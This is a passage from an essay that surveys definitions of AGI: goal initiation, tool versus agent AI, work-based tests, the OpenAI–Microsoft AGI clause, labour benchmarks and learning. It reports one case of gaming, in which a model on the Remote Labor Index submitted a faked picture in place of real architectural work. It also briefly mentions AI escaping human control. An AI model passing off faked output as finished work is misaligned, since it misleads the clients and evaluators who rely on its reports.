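The complaints about LLMs also mix goal initiation with other abilities. An employee still working on a project the boss assigned a year ago has a persistent goal but did not choose it. Formulating a task can mean working out what a vague request requires, which is part of solving the problem, or deciding what to work on, which is goal initiation. Evaluation and correction do not depend on who chose the goal.

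Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which humans and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final verdicts often matched. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when told that the matter was uncertain. This overconfidence makes a model harder to use without supervision, but it does not support the idea that a system has to choose its own goals.

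The reply also describes the technology of early 2026, and parts of it are already outdated. For example, Quattrociocchi and colleagues play down AI proofs of some open mathematical problems, arguing that certain problems had stayed open because they were obscure. AI systems have since solved much more famous problems.

*What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) lists several earlier descriptions of AGI, one of which sets a weaker requirement. It says that developers shouldn't need to intervene in an AGI system's source code after deployment, as they would with a general algorithm that has to be adapted to each new problem. This requirement is sensible, since otherwise much of the system's generality comes from the programmers. But it excludes only one kind of human help. Users could still choose every task, supply missing information and check all the answers.

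Xu doesn't adopt this description as a definition, but defines general intelligence as the ability to adapt to an open environment with limited computing resources, which makes learning the essential ingredient. Xu also requires a system to be able to solve problems its developers didn't determine in advance, but considers this insufficient on its own. Such a system needs goals to give its learning a direction, but Xu's definition doesn't require it to choose them.

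In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) interprets AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. "Full" AGI would do roughly everything top human experts can do with their minds, "autonomously and with no needed help or oversight". It could run a company or carry out original research.

Aguirre compares full AGI to a large group of top experts combined and says no human meets this standard, so it can't be necessary for general intelligence. The definition is meant instead to mark the point where AI could replace people wholesale and escape their control. Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from reaching that point.

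Aguirre also distinguishes autonomy from having goals of one's own. An autonomous system acts with relatively little outside input or oversight, while a "sovereign" system acts mainly on its own goals and constraints. He expects the two to usually go together, but he allows for an obedient agent that does what people want without supervision. So his requirement is unsupervised problem solving.

Aguirre's scheme gives some support to the opposite view, because it treats generality and autonomy as separable. Keep the Future Human lists two examples among the least worrying kinds of AI. One is a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but narrow, and the other is a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. If general systems can lack autonomy, then Aguirre's definition of AGI adds autonomy to general intelligence, and someone could accept that definition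 while agreeing with Chen and colleagues about intelligence.

### The argument from organisms

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) say in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that a truly general AI would have to identify and refine its own goals "without human intervention", and that it could do this only if it could want something. They think no program on an ordinary computer can want anything, and conclude that the current approach to AI can't produce AGI.

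Roli and colleagues start their argument with improvisation. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. They count this ability to see new uses for things as part of general intelligence, and they argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, hold bottles of wine in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since an engine block's ability to hold down paper doesn't imply that it can crack coconuts.

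Which of an object's countless properties are relevant depends on someone's goals. Roli and colleagues argue that organisms have goals because they continually make and repair themselves, so some things are good for them and others are bad. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, also argues that living systems can set intrinsic goals because they manufacture themselves. On this view, nothing matters to a program because it doesn't have to keep itself alive, and it can only work out the consequences of the categories and rules it started with. A robot that needed to open a coconut might bump into the engine block and register a hard, sharp corner, but Roli and colleagues say it would have no way of knowing that the corner was useful.

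The link between relevance and goals is the best part of the argument. Without a goal, a system would have no reason to pay attention to the engine block's corners rather than its colour. But a goal that someone else supplies also provides that reason. A person told to open a coconut they don't want to eat will still look around for something hard. So the argument shows at most that a system needs goals to improvise, not that it must come up with them itself.

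The claim that programs can't find new uses is harder to defend, because it doesn't follow from the lack of a complete list of uses. A program that can predict what happens when brittle things hit hard corners could discover that an engine block opens coconuts, even if nobody had mentioned the two together. It wouldn't need to deduce this from the block's use as a paperweight. Roli and colleagues reply that a use the program can infer was already implicit in its starting point and therefore isn't new. By that standard, nothing a program did could count as a discovery. It is also unclear why a crow's discoveries should count, since the crow relies on perception and learning abilities it already had.

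Roli and colleagues would answer that organisms aren't computers, and that what organisms do goes beyond any algorithm. That would be remarkable, because Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics, given enough time. Roli and colleagues also say that mathematical insights aren't algorithmic, citing Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch. But programs have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so either those proofs required no insight or programs can have the insight they required.

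In the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a commenter disputed another step, the claim that a program's actions don't arise from its own internal history. The commenter argued that an LLM has plenty of internal history, both in the numbers it learned during training and in the text it is currently processing. This is a fair answer to the point about history, but it doesn't address the point about needs, because a system can remember a great deal without having needs.

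Roli and colleagues accept that powerful AI systems might have "quite impressive and general abilities". They also take seriously the objection that no experiment could distinguish real agency from a sophisticated imitation, and they answer it mainly by saying that their account explains more about living things. These two concessions narrow the disagreement, because someone who defines general intelligence as broad competence could accept both and conclude that what the systems lack is something other than general intelligence.

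### Goals from built-in drives

Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Human-Machine Coexistence in Symmetrical Reality*, argues that every autonomous machine should have a system of values that generates its motivation. According to Zhang, the Tong test, a proposed evaluation for AGI, requires a system to act on values, generate its own tasks and transfer its abilities between tasks. To meet the first two requirements, a system must initiate its own goals.

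*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes an attempt to build such a system, a simulated household agent with seven built-in values. One value drives the agent to keep its hunger, energy and physical comfort in balance, another to achieve things, and a third to turn mundane activities into meaningful rituals. The researchers adapted the list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. They removed power, for instance, because there is nobody else in the house for the agent to have power over. Weighting the values differently gives the agent different personalities.

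Suppose an agent like this tidies the living room before it relaxes, although nobody asked it to. If this counts as goal initiation, then goal initiation is fairly easy to achieve. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts whenever it detects dirt does it in a crude form, but few people would therefore consider it more generally intelligent than a language model that waits for questions.

If the simulated agent doesn't count because its designers supplied its drives, then humans don't seem to qualify either, since nobody chooses to feel hungry or to enjoy company. People can resist some of their drives, but they usually do so because of other things they care about, and a machine could have conflicting drives too. Jaeger would presumably say that the agent's hunger isn't real because the agent can't starve. That may be an important difference between machines and living things, but Jaeger would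 still need to explain why a system must be able to starve to be good at mathematics, law and giving advice.

The view that general intelligence must set its own goals probably gets much of its appeal from subgoals. Someone whose boss tells them to reopen a failed restaurant by June has to decide to find a cook, renew the licence and work out why the customers left, even though the boss didn't specifically ask for any of these. A system that couldn't set such subgoals would be bad at most long tasks, so anyone who requires unsupervised problem solving already requires it to form new goals in this sense. This view also requires the system to choose the final goal, which ordinary jobs often don't involve. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) even describes AGI as "work on command".

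Some human patients come close to being oracles. In a 2001 review, *Auto-activation deficit*, the neurologists Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois described people with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Left alone, these patients may do nothing for hours and report that their minds are empty. When prompted, they can answer questions and solve problems much better than their inactivity would suggest. It would be strange to say that such a patient loses general intelligence when left alone and regains it when prompted. These cases suggest that a person can have general intelligence while initiating almost nothing. They don't show that a mind could develop it without ever pursuing its own goals, because the patients had done so before their injuries.

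### Tools, services and scientists

Oracles don't initiate goals, and their only action is to answer questions. Whether such a system could be broadly competent has come up mostly in debates about safety, because a system that only gives advice seems less dangerous than one that carries it out.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this point in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of an organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver free to ignore it. An agent and a tool might do the same calculation to find the action that best serves some objective. The agent then performs the action, whereas the tool presents its findings, including the alternatives, to a person. Karnofsky thought developers could build extremely capable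 AI as a tool.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, instead imagined a large collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a book or designing a circuit. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could expand to cover almost anything people wanted. Some services might act as agents within their own tasks, but the breadth would belong to the collection as a whole, which would not need a single agent with long-term goals in charge of it.

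Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. The system would try to describe the world accurately and would have no preferences about what happens in it. Bengio and his colleagues hope it could speed up research and also act as a guardrail, by estimating how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm.

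All of these are proposals, so they can't prove by example that broad competence is possible without agency. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs, partly for economic reasons. A person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its AI act will tend to outcompete one that only takes its AI's advice.

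The other part concerns intelligence itself. A system that has to explain why a bridge is vibrating could look up the original drawings, simulate the effect of wind or ask for a sensor on one of the cables. It can't do everything, so it has to choose, and each result affects what it should try next. Gwern argues that a system that learns to make such choices well will give better answers than one that passively processes whatever it receives. This is a problem for Karnofsky's tool, which calculates the best action from existing data and never collects more. Chen and colleagues' oracle avoids the problem only because they stipulate that its answers are accurate, without saying how it gets them.

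The development of LLMs since then fits Gwern's argument fairly well. Aguirre describes how developers trained models to generate and work through several approaches before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which human experts average 70%, he reports that GPT-4o scored 56%, while two later models that reason at length, o1 and o3, scored 78% and 88%. The models also differed in other ways, so choosing what to compute may not explain the whole gain. The later models also show that a system can make these choices within the limits of a question, trying several approaches and stopping once it has answered.

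### The practical claim and the conceptual claim

Gwern's argument is about which systems will be more capable and useful. It could be correct without showing that a tool can't be generally intelligent. A doctor who isn't allowed to order tests will make worse diagnoses, but she is no less generally intelligent. Similarly, tools could always do worse than agents and still be good enough at enough kinds of task to count as generally intelligent.

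The stronger, conceptual claim is that a system without agency couldn't be generally intelligent, however good its answers were. One reason to doubt this is that people can supply the actions without supplying any of the intelligence. At computer chess tournaments, for example, human operators have often moved the pieces for the programs, but the programs get the credit for winning.

A chess program at least gets a turn after each of its opponent's moves, whereas an oracle may sit idle while a farm floods because nobody thinks to ask about the weather. A programmer could fix this with a few lines of code that send the oracle the latest camera images every minute, ask what to do next to keep the farm running, and pass the answer to the farm's machinery. The combined system would be an agent. It would detect the rising water without anyone asking, and could work on the farm's problems for months.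 Changing the question to "What is most worth doing now?" would even give it a form of goal initiation.

Those few lines of code contain almost no intelligence, so nearly all of the agent's intelligence must already have been in the oracle. Someone who accepts the conceptual claim has to say that general intelligence appeared when the programmer added a timer. The code produces a capable agent only if the oracle is good at deciding what to do, including how to react when a plan fails, but an oracle can have this judgement without using it unprompted. The example also makes Gwern's practical prediction more plausible, because if a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent, somebody will probably write them.

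## The view that AI must be able to do most human jobs

Some people think the way to find out whether an AI has general intelligence is to let it try the work that people now do for pay. They care less about whether it has its own goals than about whether it can do that work. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* replaces the question "can it think?" with "can it hold down a job?"

### Why work might be the right test

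Paid work involves a wide range of problems. In one morning, a receptionist at a dental practice might calm a frightened child, make sense of a garbled voicemail and notice that the files of two patients with the same name have been mixed up. The receptionist doesn't know these problems in advance, so can't rehearse for them as a student would for an exam.

Benchmarks are easier to prepare for than jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effect on the economy. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, while employers also need work done that is hard to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models for a benchmark, as schools teach to a test.

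Mistakes also cost employers and customers money. A researcher who wrongly accepts an answer on a benchmark loses very little, but a restaurant whose bookkeeper invents invoices may have to pay a fine. If many employers and customers kept paying for a system's work when they could hire a person instead, that would be better evidence of its ability than a high test score.

All of this supports treating success at many jobs as evidence of general intelligence. The claim that a system *must* be able to do most jobs is much stronger, and its proponents have disagreed about what that would involve.

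### Tests based on work

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He argued that AI is not truly human-level unless machines can do most of the tasks people do for pay. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a machine without a body would fail a good part of the test. But the machine wouldn't always have to work unsupervised, since a roofer's helper spends much of the day following the roofer's instructions.

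MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces the coffee test to a 2007 interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that nobody would ever build a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house. In 2012, Goertzel suggested a different test, in which a robot would enrol at a university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and earn a degree. MIRI thought this was probably harder than making coffee, and that the employment test was harder still.

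In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test that an AI could take without a body. The AI gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would have to research the market, design a product, find a manufacturer and sell the product, though Suleyman allowed for people to approve some steps. He meant it to test for "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he expected before AGI.

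| Test or definition | What the machine must do | Must it work unsupervised? | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Do the jobs that people do for pay | As much as a human employee | Yes |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | Yes | Yes |
| Robot student | Earn a university degree | Mostly, but it has teachers | Yes |
| Suleyman's test | Turn $100,000 into $1 million | Mostly, with some approvals | No |
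| OpenAI's definition | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Yes, to a high degree | Unclear |

Stephen Hawking could not have made the coffee or helped the roofer, so passing tests that require a body can't be necessary for general intelligence. Almost everyone would fail Suleyman's test too. Passing it once might not show much ability, because a system could get lucky. If a reckless strategy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working and a thousand systems try it independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Running a business for a long time would be better evidence, and researchers have tried this with AI on a smaller scale.

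### OpenAI's definition

In OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI still had this definition on its website in August 2026. "Highly autonomous" presumably rules out a system that needs a person to check every step, but the charter doesn't specify how much supervision is allowed. Outperforming humans is also a stricter requirement than most employees face, since they only have to do their jobs acceptably.

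The charter doesn't mention bodies either. Taken literally, "work" includes physical work, in which case software alone would probably not be enough. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages, both less than half.

People often narrow the definition to leave out physical work. For example, Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's definition as covering economically valuable cognitive tasks, although the word "cognitive" isn't in OpenAI's charter. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a longer trend in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. She says common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The definitions narrowed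 to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a definition of this narrower kind, under which AGI is AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. By that standard, he considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. But he acknowledges that the definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. The definition is a reasonable thing to measure, but it loses some of the variety that made paid work attractive as a test.

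### The contract with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a financial reason to agree on when AGI had arrived. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, under a contract that would end its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public during the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

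OpenAI and Microsoft later added a more concrete criterion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information about a 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit criterion as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform humans at most work.

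Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. Apple made more than $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, mainly by selling phones. Conversely, if several companies had equally good AGI, competition might push prices so low that none of them made much money. The figure makes more sense as protection for investors, who could otherwise have lost their rights before they got their full return.

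Fortune reported that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried it might declare AGI too early. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032, even if AGI came sooner. In February 2026, a joint statement on the website of OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed, but didn't give the definition.

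Two months later, the companies separated the payments from AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or explain what happened to the panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, which is a reasonable reading of the new payment terms. When Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era that September, the payments no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

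The contract suggests that the charter's definition is hard to apply, though it doesn't settle what general intelligence is. The companies had a strong incentive to make the definition precise, but they ended up using dates for the payments instead.

### Tasks and jobs

The definition is hard to apply partly because "most work" could mean most tasks or most jobs, and experts have given very different forecasts for the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Some of them forecast when "unaided machines" would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the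 paper calls full automation of labour. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues also told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. Laws and customs therefore shouldn't explain the 69-year gap.

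Perhaps some respondents thought about adoption anyway. Hospitals might still employ human surgeons in 2080, for example, whatever machines can do by then. But the gap may also reflect a difference between a job and a list of its tasks. An office manager orders supplies, books rooms and pays bills, but also has to notice when a supplier is overcharging and decide whether that matters more than today's bookings. A system could do everything in the manager's job description when asked and still be a bad office manager. Anyone who defines AGI by work should therefore say whether a system has to do the tasks or hold down the jobs.

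The survey is now more useful for this distinction than for its dates, because forecasts were already changing quickly when the researchers answered in 2023. A similar survey a year earlier had put the two dates at 2060 and 2164.

### How much paid work AI can do

Two benchmarks use samples of real paid work. One is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Its 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan, come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

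The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, covering fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to complete the project without human help. Three human evaluators then vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

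Scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, show how much the choice of work matters.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work tested | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations | Freelance projects in many file formats |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| GPT-5.2 at least as good as the professional | 70.9% | 2.5% |

The two benchmarks used different settings and judges, which may explain some of the gap between their scores. Neither score measures the percentage of jobs that AI can do. GDPval tasks come with most of the information needed, while RLI projects often require specialised design software. Neither benchmark includes physical work, and the RLI also leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with clients.

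Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. They think a benchmark for the best models should focus on areas where those models will have the most impact, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and they leave out government and real estate. That focus makes sense for tracking expensive models, but sampling the whole economy is the better way to find out whether AI can do *most* work.

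AI has improved quickly on the RLI. When the benchmark launched in late 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of projects to the required standard. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of about one project. Better models may not explain the whole improvement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer tests also gave models better software, larger budgets and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

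Even with the second AI, humans still needed to check the work. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom that it had faked with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.25%.

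The RLI also suggests that jobs that take humans longer aren't always harder for AI. Models did no worse on longer projects. They needed only minutes for some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they struggled to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of employees. A system that does two-thirds of a task well may save its user a lot of time, but it is far from doing the job unsupervised, because someone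 still has to find and fix the rest.

### Being able to replace workers and actually replacing them

Whether AI replaces workers also depends on things that have little to do with its intelligence. The law may require a human doctor to sign a prescription. An AI may cost more than the person it would replace, or customers may not trust it. A government ban on AI in all paid work would keep it from replacing workers without making it less intelligent.

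People who define AGI by work can reply that they mean the *ability* to replace workers, whether or not anyone uses it. This is a good reply, and it fits the survey's instruction to ignore adoption and Morris and colleagues' view that a capable system needn't be deployed to count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and distinguish AGI from AI that could make human labour obsolete, which they call "Replacement AI".

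Technology can also replace workers without being able to do their jobs. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, points out in an OECD publication that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Travel websites, for example, took over much of travel agents' work, although none could have done a travel agent's job. Human-level abilities may therefore be irrelevant to predicting how useful AI will be.

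Employment figures are weak evidence about general intelligence. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Some of these companies may have used AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Others may have found that nine people with AI could do the work of ten, which doesn't mean the AI could do anyone's job alone. AI can also change the work people do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, based on research with Upwork in November 2026, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

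In software development, AI has increased one part of the work much more than the final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

This could happen because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 36 of them coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, a 180% increase, the coding takes about 13 hours and the whole release takes 77. The team can then produce about 30% more releases in the same time, because people still spend 64 hours on things like choosing features and reviewing code. The real causes may be different, and we can't tell from the release figures alone whether AI was unable to do the remaining work or people chose not to let it.

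### Could any human pass?

A score of 21% on the RLI is well short of "most" work, but it is probably much higher than any one person would get. Each freelancer in the comparison worked in their own field, and an architect who also had to animate an advert, design a ring and transcribe a song would be unlikely to satisfy all four clients. A typical adult can do only a few jobs well, and a ten-year-old can't do any, but both are generally intelligent. So general intelligence can't require being able to do most jobs.

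Nilsson's original proposal partly answers this objection. He wanted a system that people could *teach* to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. Most adults could learn far more jobs than they ever do, so this standard compares AI with humans more fairly. It is still too demanding if it covers nearly every job, because many people could never become surgeons, however long they trained. It also changes the requirement from doing jobs to learning them.

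It is also doubtful that doing most jobs is sufficient for general intelligence. Most American workers in 1800 worked on farms, and machines have since taken over most of that work. Someone in 1800 who defined AGI as machines that could do most existing work might have had to apply the term to self-driving tractors and harvesters. Similarly, thousands of specialised programs might one day do most of today's jobs between them, although none could do more than one.

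Even if the whole collection counts as a single system, as with Drexler's AI services, it might still be unable to do anything its developers hadn't planned for. When farm work disappeared, people moved into jobs that hadn't existed before, while the harvesters could still only harvest. It would be very hard to call a system narrow if it could take up new kinds of work as they appeared, without developers building a new program for each.

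## The view that AI must learn or improve itself

Nilsson proposed a machine that people could teach to do any job, which makes the ability to learn more important than existing skills. Many researchers also emphasize learning. Others go further and expect a generally intelligent AI to improve itself or build better AI. These expectations involve four abilities, and most people have only two of them.

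| Ability | What changes | Can ordinary adults do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a task from a few examples | How the system handles the current task | Yes |
| Continual learning | What the system knows and can do from then on | Yes |
| Self-redesign | The system's own structure or way of learning | No |
| AI research that yields better successors | Another system | Only a few specialists |

A language model might file an invoice correctly under an unusual rule after seeing three examples. If it has lost the rule by the next conversation, it has learned a task from a few examples but hasn't learned continually. A violinist who improves over twenty years learns continually without redesigning her brain, and engineers who build a better AI model don't redesign their brains either.

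### Learning new tasks

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, defined AGI in *The Technological Singularity* (2015) as AI that isn't specialised for particular tasks but can learn to do as broad a range of them as a human can. A system could meet this definition while knowing very little, just as a bright child who can't draft a contract could learn to be a lawyer. The definition doesn't limit how long the learning may take, so it would also cover a system that needed a thousand years of practice to learn a routine task such as filing invoices.

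François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, put the cost of learning at the centre of his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how much skill it gains from what it has to work with. To compare two systems fairly, he takes four things into account:

- The scope is the range of tasks on which researchers compare the systems.
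- Priors are the knowledge and abilities a system has before it starts learning a task.
- Experience is the practice or data it gets while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those it met in practice.

Suppose Ana and Ben reach the same standard at a new card game, Ana after ten hands and Ben after a thousand. Ana seems to learn more efficiently because she needed less experience. But if she grew up playing a similar game, her priors may explain the difference. And if Ben's opponents used strategies he had never seen, while Ana's used familiar ones, he faced greater generalisation difficulty and deserves more credit.

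Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns because, with enough data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system excellent at one task without making it any better at learning the next. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but couldn't have learned draughts.

His definition is harder to apply to a language model, which processes more text in training than a person could read in many lifetimes. If that text counts as experience, the model is a very inefficient learner. If it counts as priors, like the abilities humans inherit through evolution, the model can learn some new tasks from very few examples, but much of that ability comes from its priors. Either way, the model is less intelligent by this definition than its skills suggest. This matters for predicting how it will handle something truly new, but less for judging whether it is broadly competent now, just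 as a patient has little reason to care how long a surgeon took to learn an operation.

### Why advance preparation runs out

The best argument for requiring some learning is that nobody can prepare a system for every task. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited. A card game with 100 optional rules, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. Nobody could train a system on each one separately, so a system that can play whichever version its users choose must work out how to play from the rules. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy would have less of it for each task as the number of tasks grew.

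So general intelligence seems to require the first ability in the table, or something close to it. A system that couldn't use new information during a task couldn't follow a conversation. But the argument doesn't show that the learning has to last, because the card player could read the rules, play well and then forget the game.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and conclude that humans aren't generally intelligent either. They say Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is bad at chess by any objective standard, because ordinary computers beat him easily. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real brains never have enough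 of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are probably right that humans can do only a tiny fraction of what is mathematically possible, but that doesn't make "general" the wrong word. "Tall" is a useful description of people even though nobody is tall compared with a skyscraper. If humans are the standard example of general intelligence, the same limit can't disqualify a system.

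They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, in which David Wolpert and William Macready showed, roughly, that no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. The theorem applies to methods of learning too, so it is no reason to define AGI by learning rather than by existing skills. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their goal to useful tasks. They want AI that can learn to beat humans at anything humans do, and to do useful things that humans can't. But people who define AGI by existing skills can limit their list of tasks in the same way.

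Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring progress by how quickly a system learns, and they consider it an advantage that researchers can measure this. But researchers would still have to choose which tasks to time. A system might learn those quickly and others slowly, so the tasks would still need to be a representative sample.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accepts that language models can handle a huge variety of tasks but argues that they still rely on people to adapt them to new ones. People write the prompts, choose the settings for further training and decide which documents to supply, so in Kriuk's words, "The human has been moved, not removed." The need for further training supports this argument, because a system that had to go back to its developer before each new task wouldn't be very adaptable. The need for prompts is weaker evidence, because human employees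 also need someone to explain the job, and this alone doesn't show that they are bad at learning.

### Continual learning

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the part of Hendrycks and colleagues' test closest to continual learning. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have no comparable score. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that software can partly make up for this weakness by saving a model's earlier work.

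Keeping notes isn't quite the same as learning. A temporary receptionist at a dental practice could read in a handover file which patients are nervous and which supplier tends to overcharge, but the regular receptionist also knows many things nobody thought to write down. Notes help even less with skills, since nobody becomes a good violinist by reading a description of yesterday's practice. A model that relies on notes also has to find and read the right ones every time.

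The case of Henry Molaison, whom researchers long called H.M., suggests that general intelligence doesn't require continual learning. A brain operation in 1953 left him unable to form lasting memories of new facts and events. He could have a sensible conversation with someone and fail to recognise them soon afterwards. But he still had an above-average IQ and enjoyed crosswords, so it would be very odd to say that he had lost his general intelligence.

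Molaison is an imperfect counterexample because he could still improve at some physical skills through practice, and he had learned normally for 27 years before the operation. But a trained model also acquired its abilities in the past, so his earlier learning can't justify including him and excluding the model.

After the operation, Molaison needed other people to look after him until he died. Similarly, a system that forgets each day's work needs a person or a piece of software to keep it up to date. Continual learning therefore matters much more for long unsupervised work than for general intelligence itself.

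### Redesigning itself and building successors

The classic argument about machines that build better machines comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design an even better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left humans far behind.

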